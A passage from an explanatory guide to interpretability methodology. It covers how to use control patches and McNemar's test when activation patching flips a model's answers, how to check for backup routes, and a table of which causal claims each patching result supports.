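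Because many flips are near-ties, each real patch needs a control patch of the same size, such as a difference taken from an unrelated question. Suppose the real patch removes 60 of 100 flips and the control removes 45, including 30 that both remove. McNemar's test compares the flips that only one patch removes, which are 30 for the real patch and 15 for the control, and gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. The real patch probably has a specific effect, but one that accounts for fewer than 60 flips.

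Patching a whole hidden state also changes more than the hypothesized shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching, along with unnatural states and results that hold only on a narrow dataset. It recommends repeating the test on new kinds of prompts. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original state and its replacement. The largest state changes may therefore be the hardest to interpret, even if they are the easiest to detect.

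If the flip still occurs after the patch, a backup route may have produced it, so the researcher should also copy the shifted state into the unpushed run and see whether the flip appears. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the output is 1 if either of two copies of an input bit is 1. When the input is 1, setting one copy to 0 leaves the output at 1, but when the input is 0, setting one copy to 1 changes the output to 1.

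### What each result permits

The claims in this table apply only to the model, the questions and the source of difference that the researcher tested.

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| A state event was certain at the first position counted | None about order |
| The state event comes first, but no more often than in the shuffles | Temporal precedence, at the rate chance predicts |
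| The state event comes first more often than in the shuffles | The state event is associated with later flips; a common cause is possible |
| The same result on new questions, with similar margins compared | Predictive precedence |
| The flip comes first in some runs | The measured state event didn't cause the flip in those runs; a smaller or different state change may have |
| Removing the state change prevents more flips than the control patch does | Causal precedence for some of the flips |
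| Removing it does no better than the control, but adding it to the other run causes flips | The state change can cause flips, but the test didn't show that these flips needed it |
| Neither removing nor adding it does better than the control | No evidence of causation; a small effect or a joint effect with another state is possible |
| Removing it changes the final answer only if the model may write different text | The state change affects the answer through the text |
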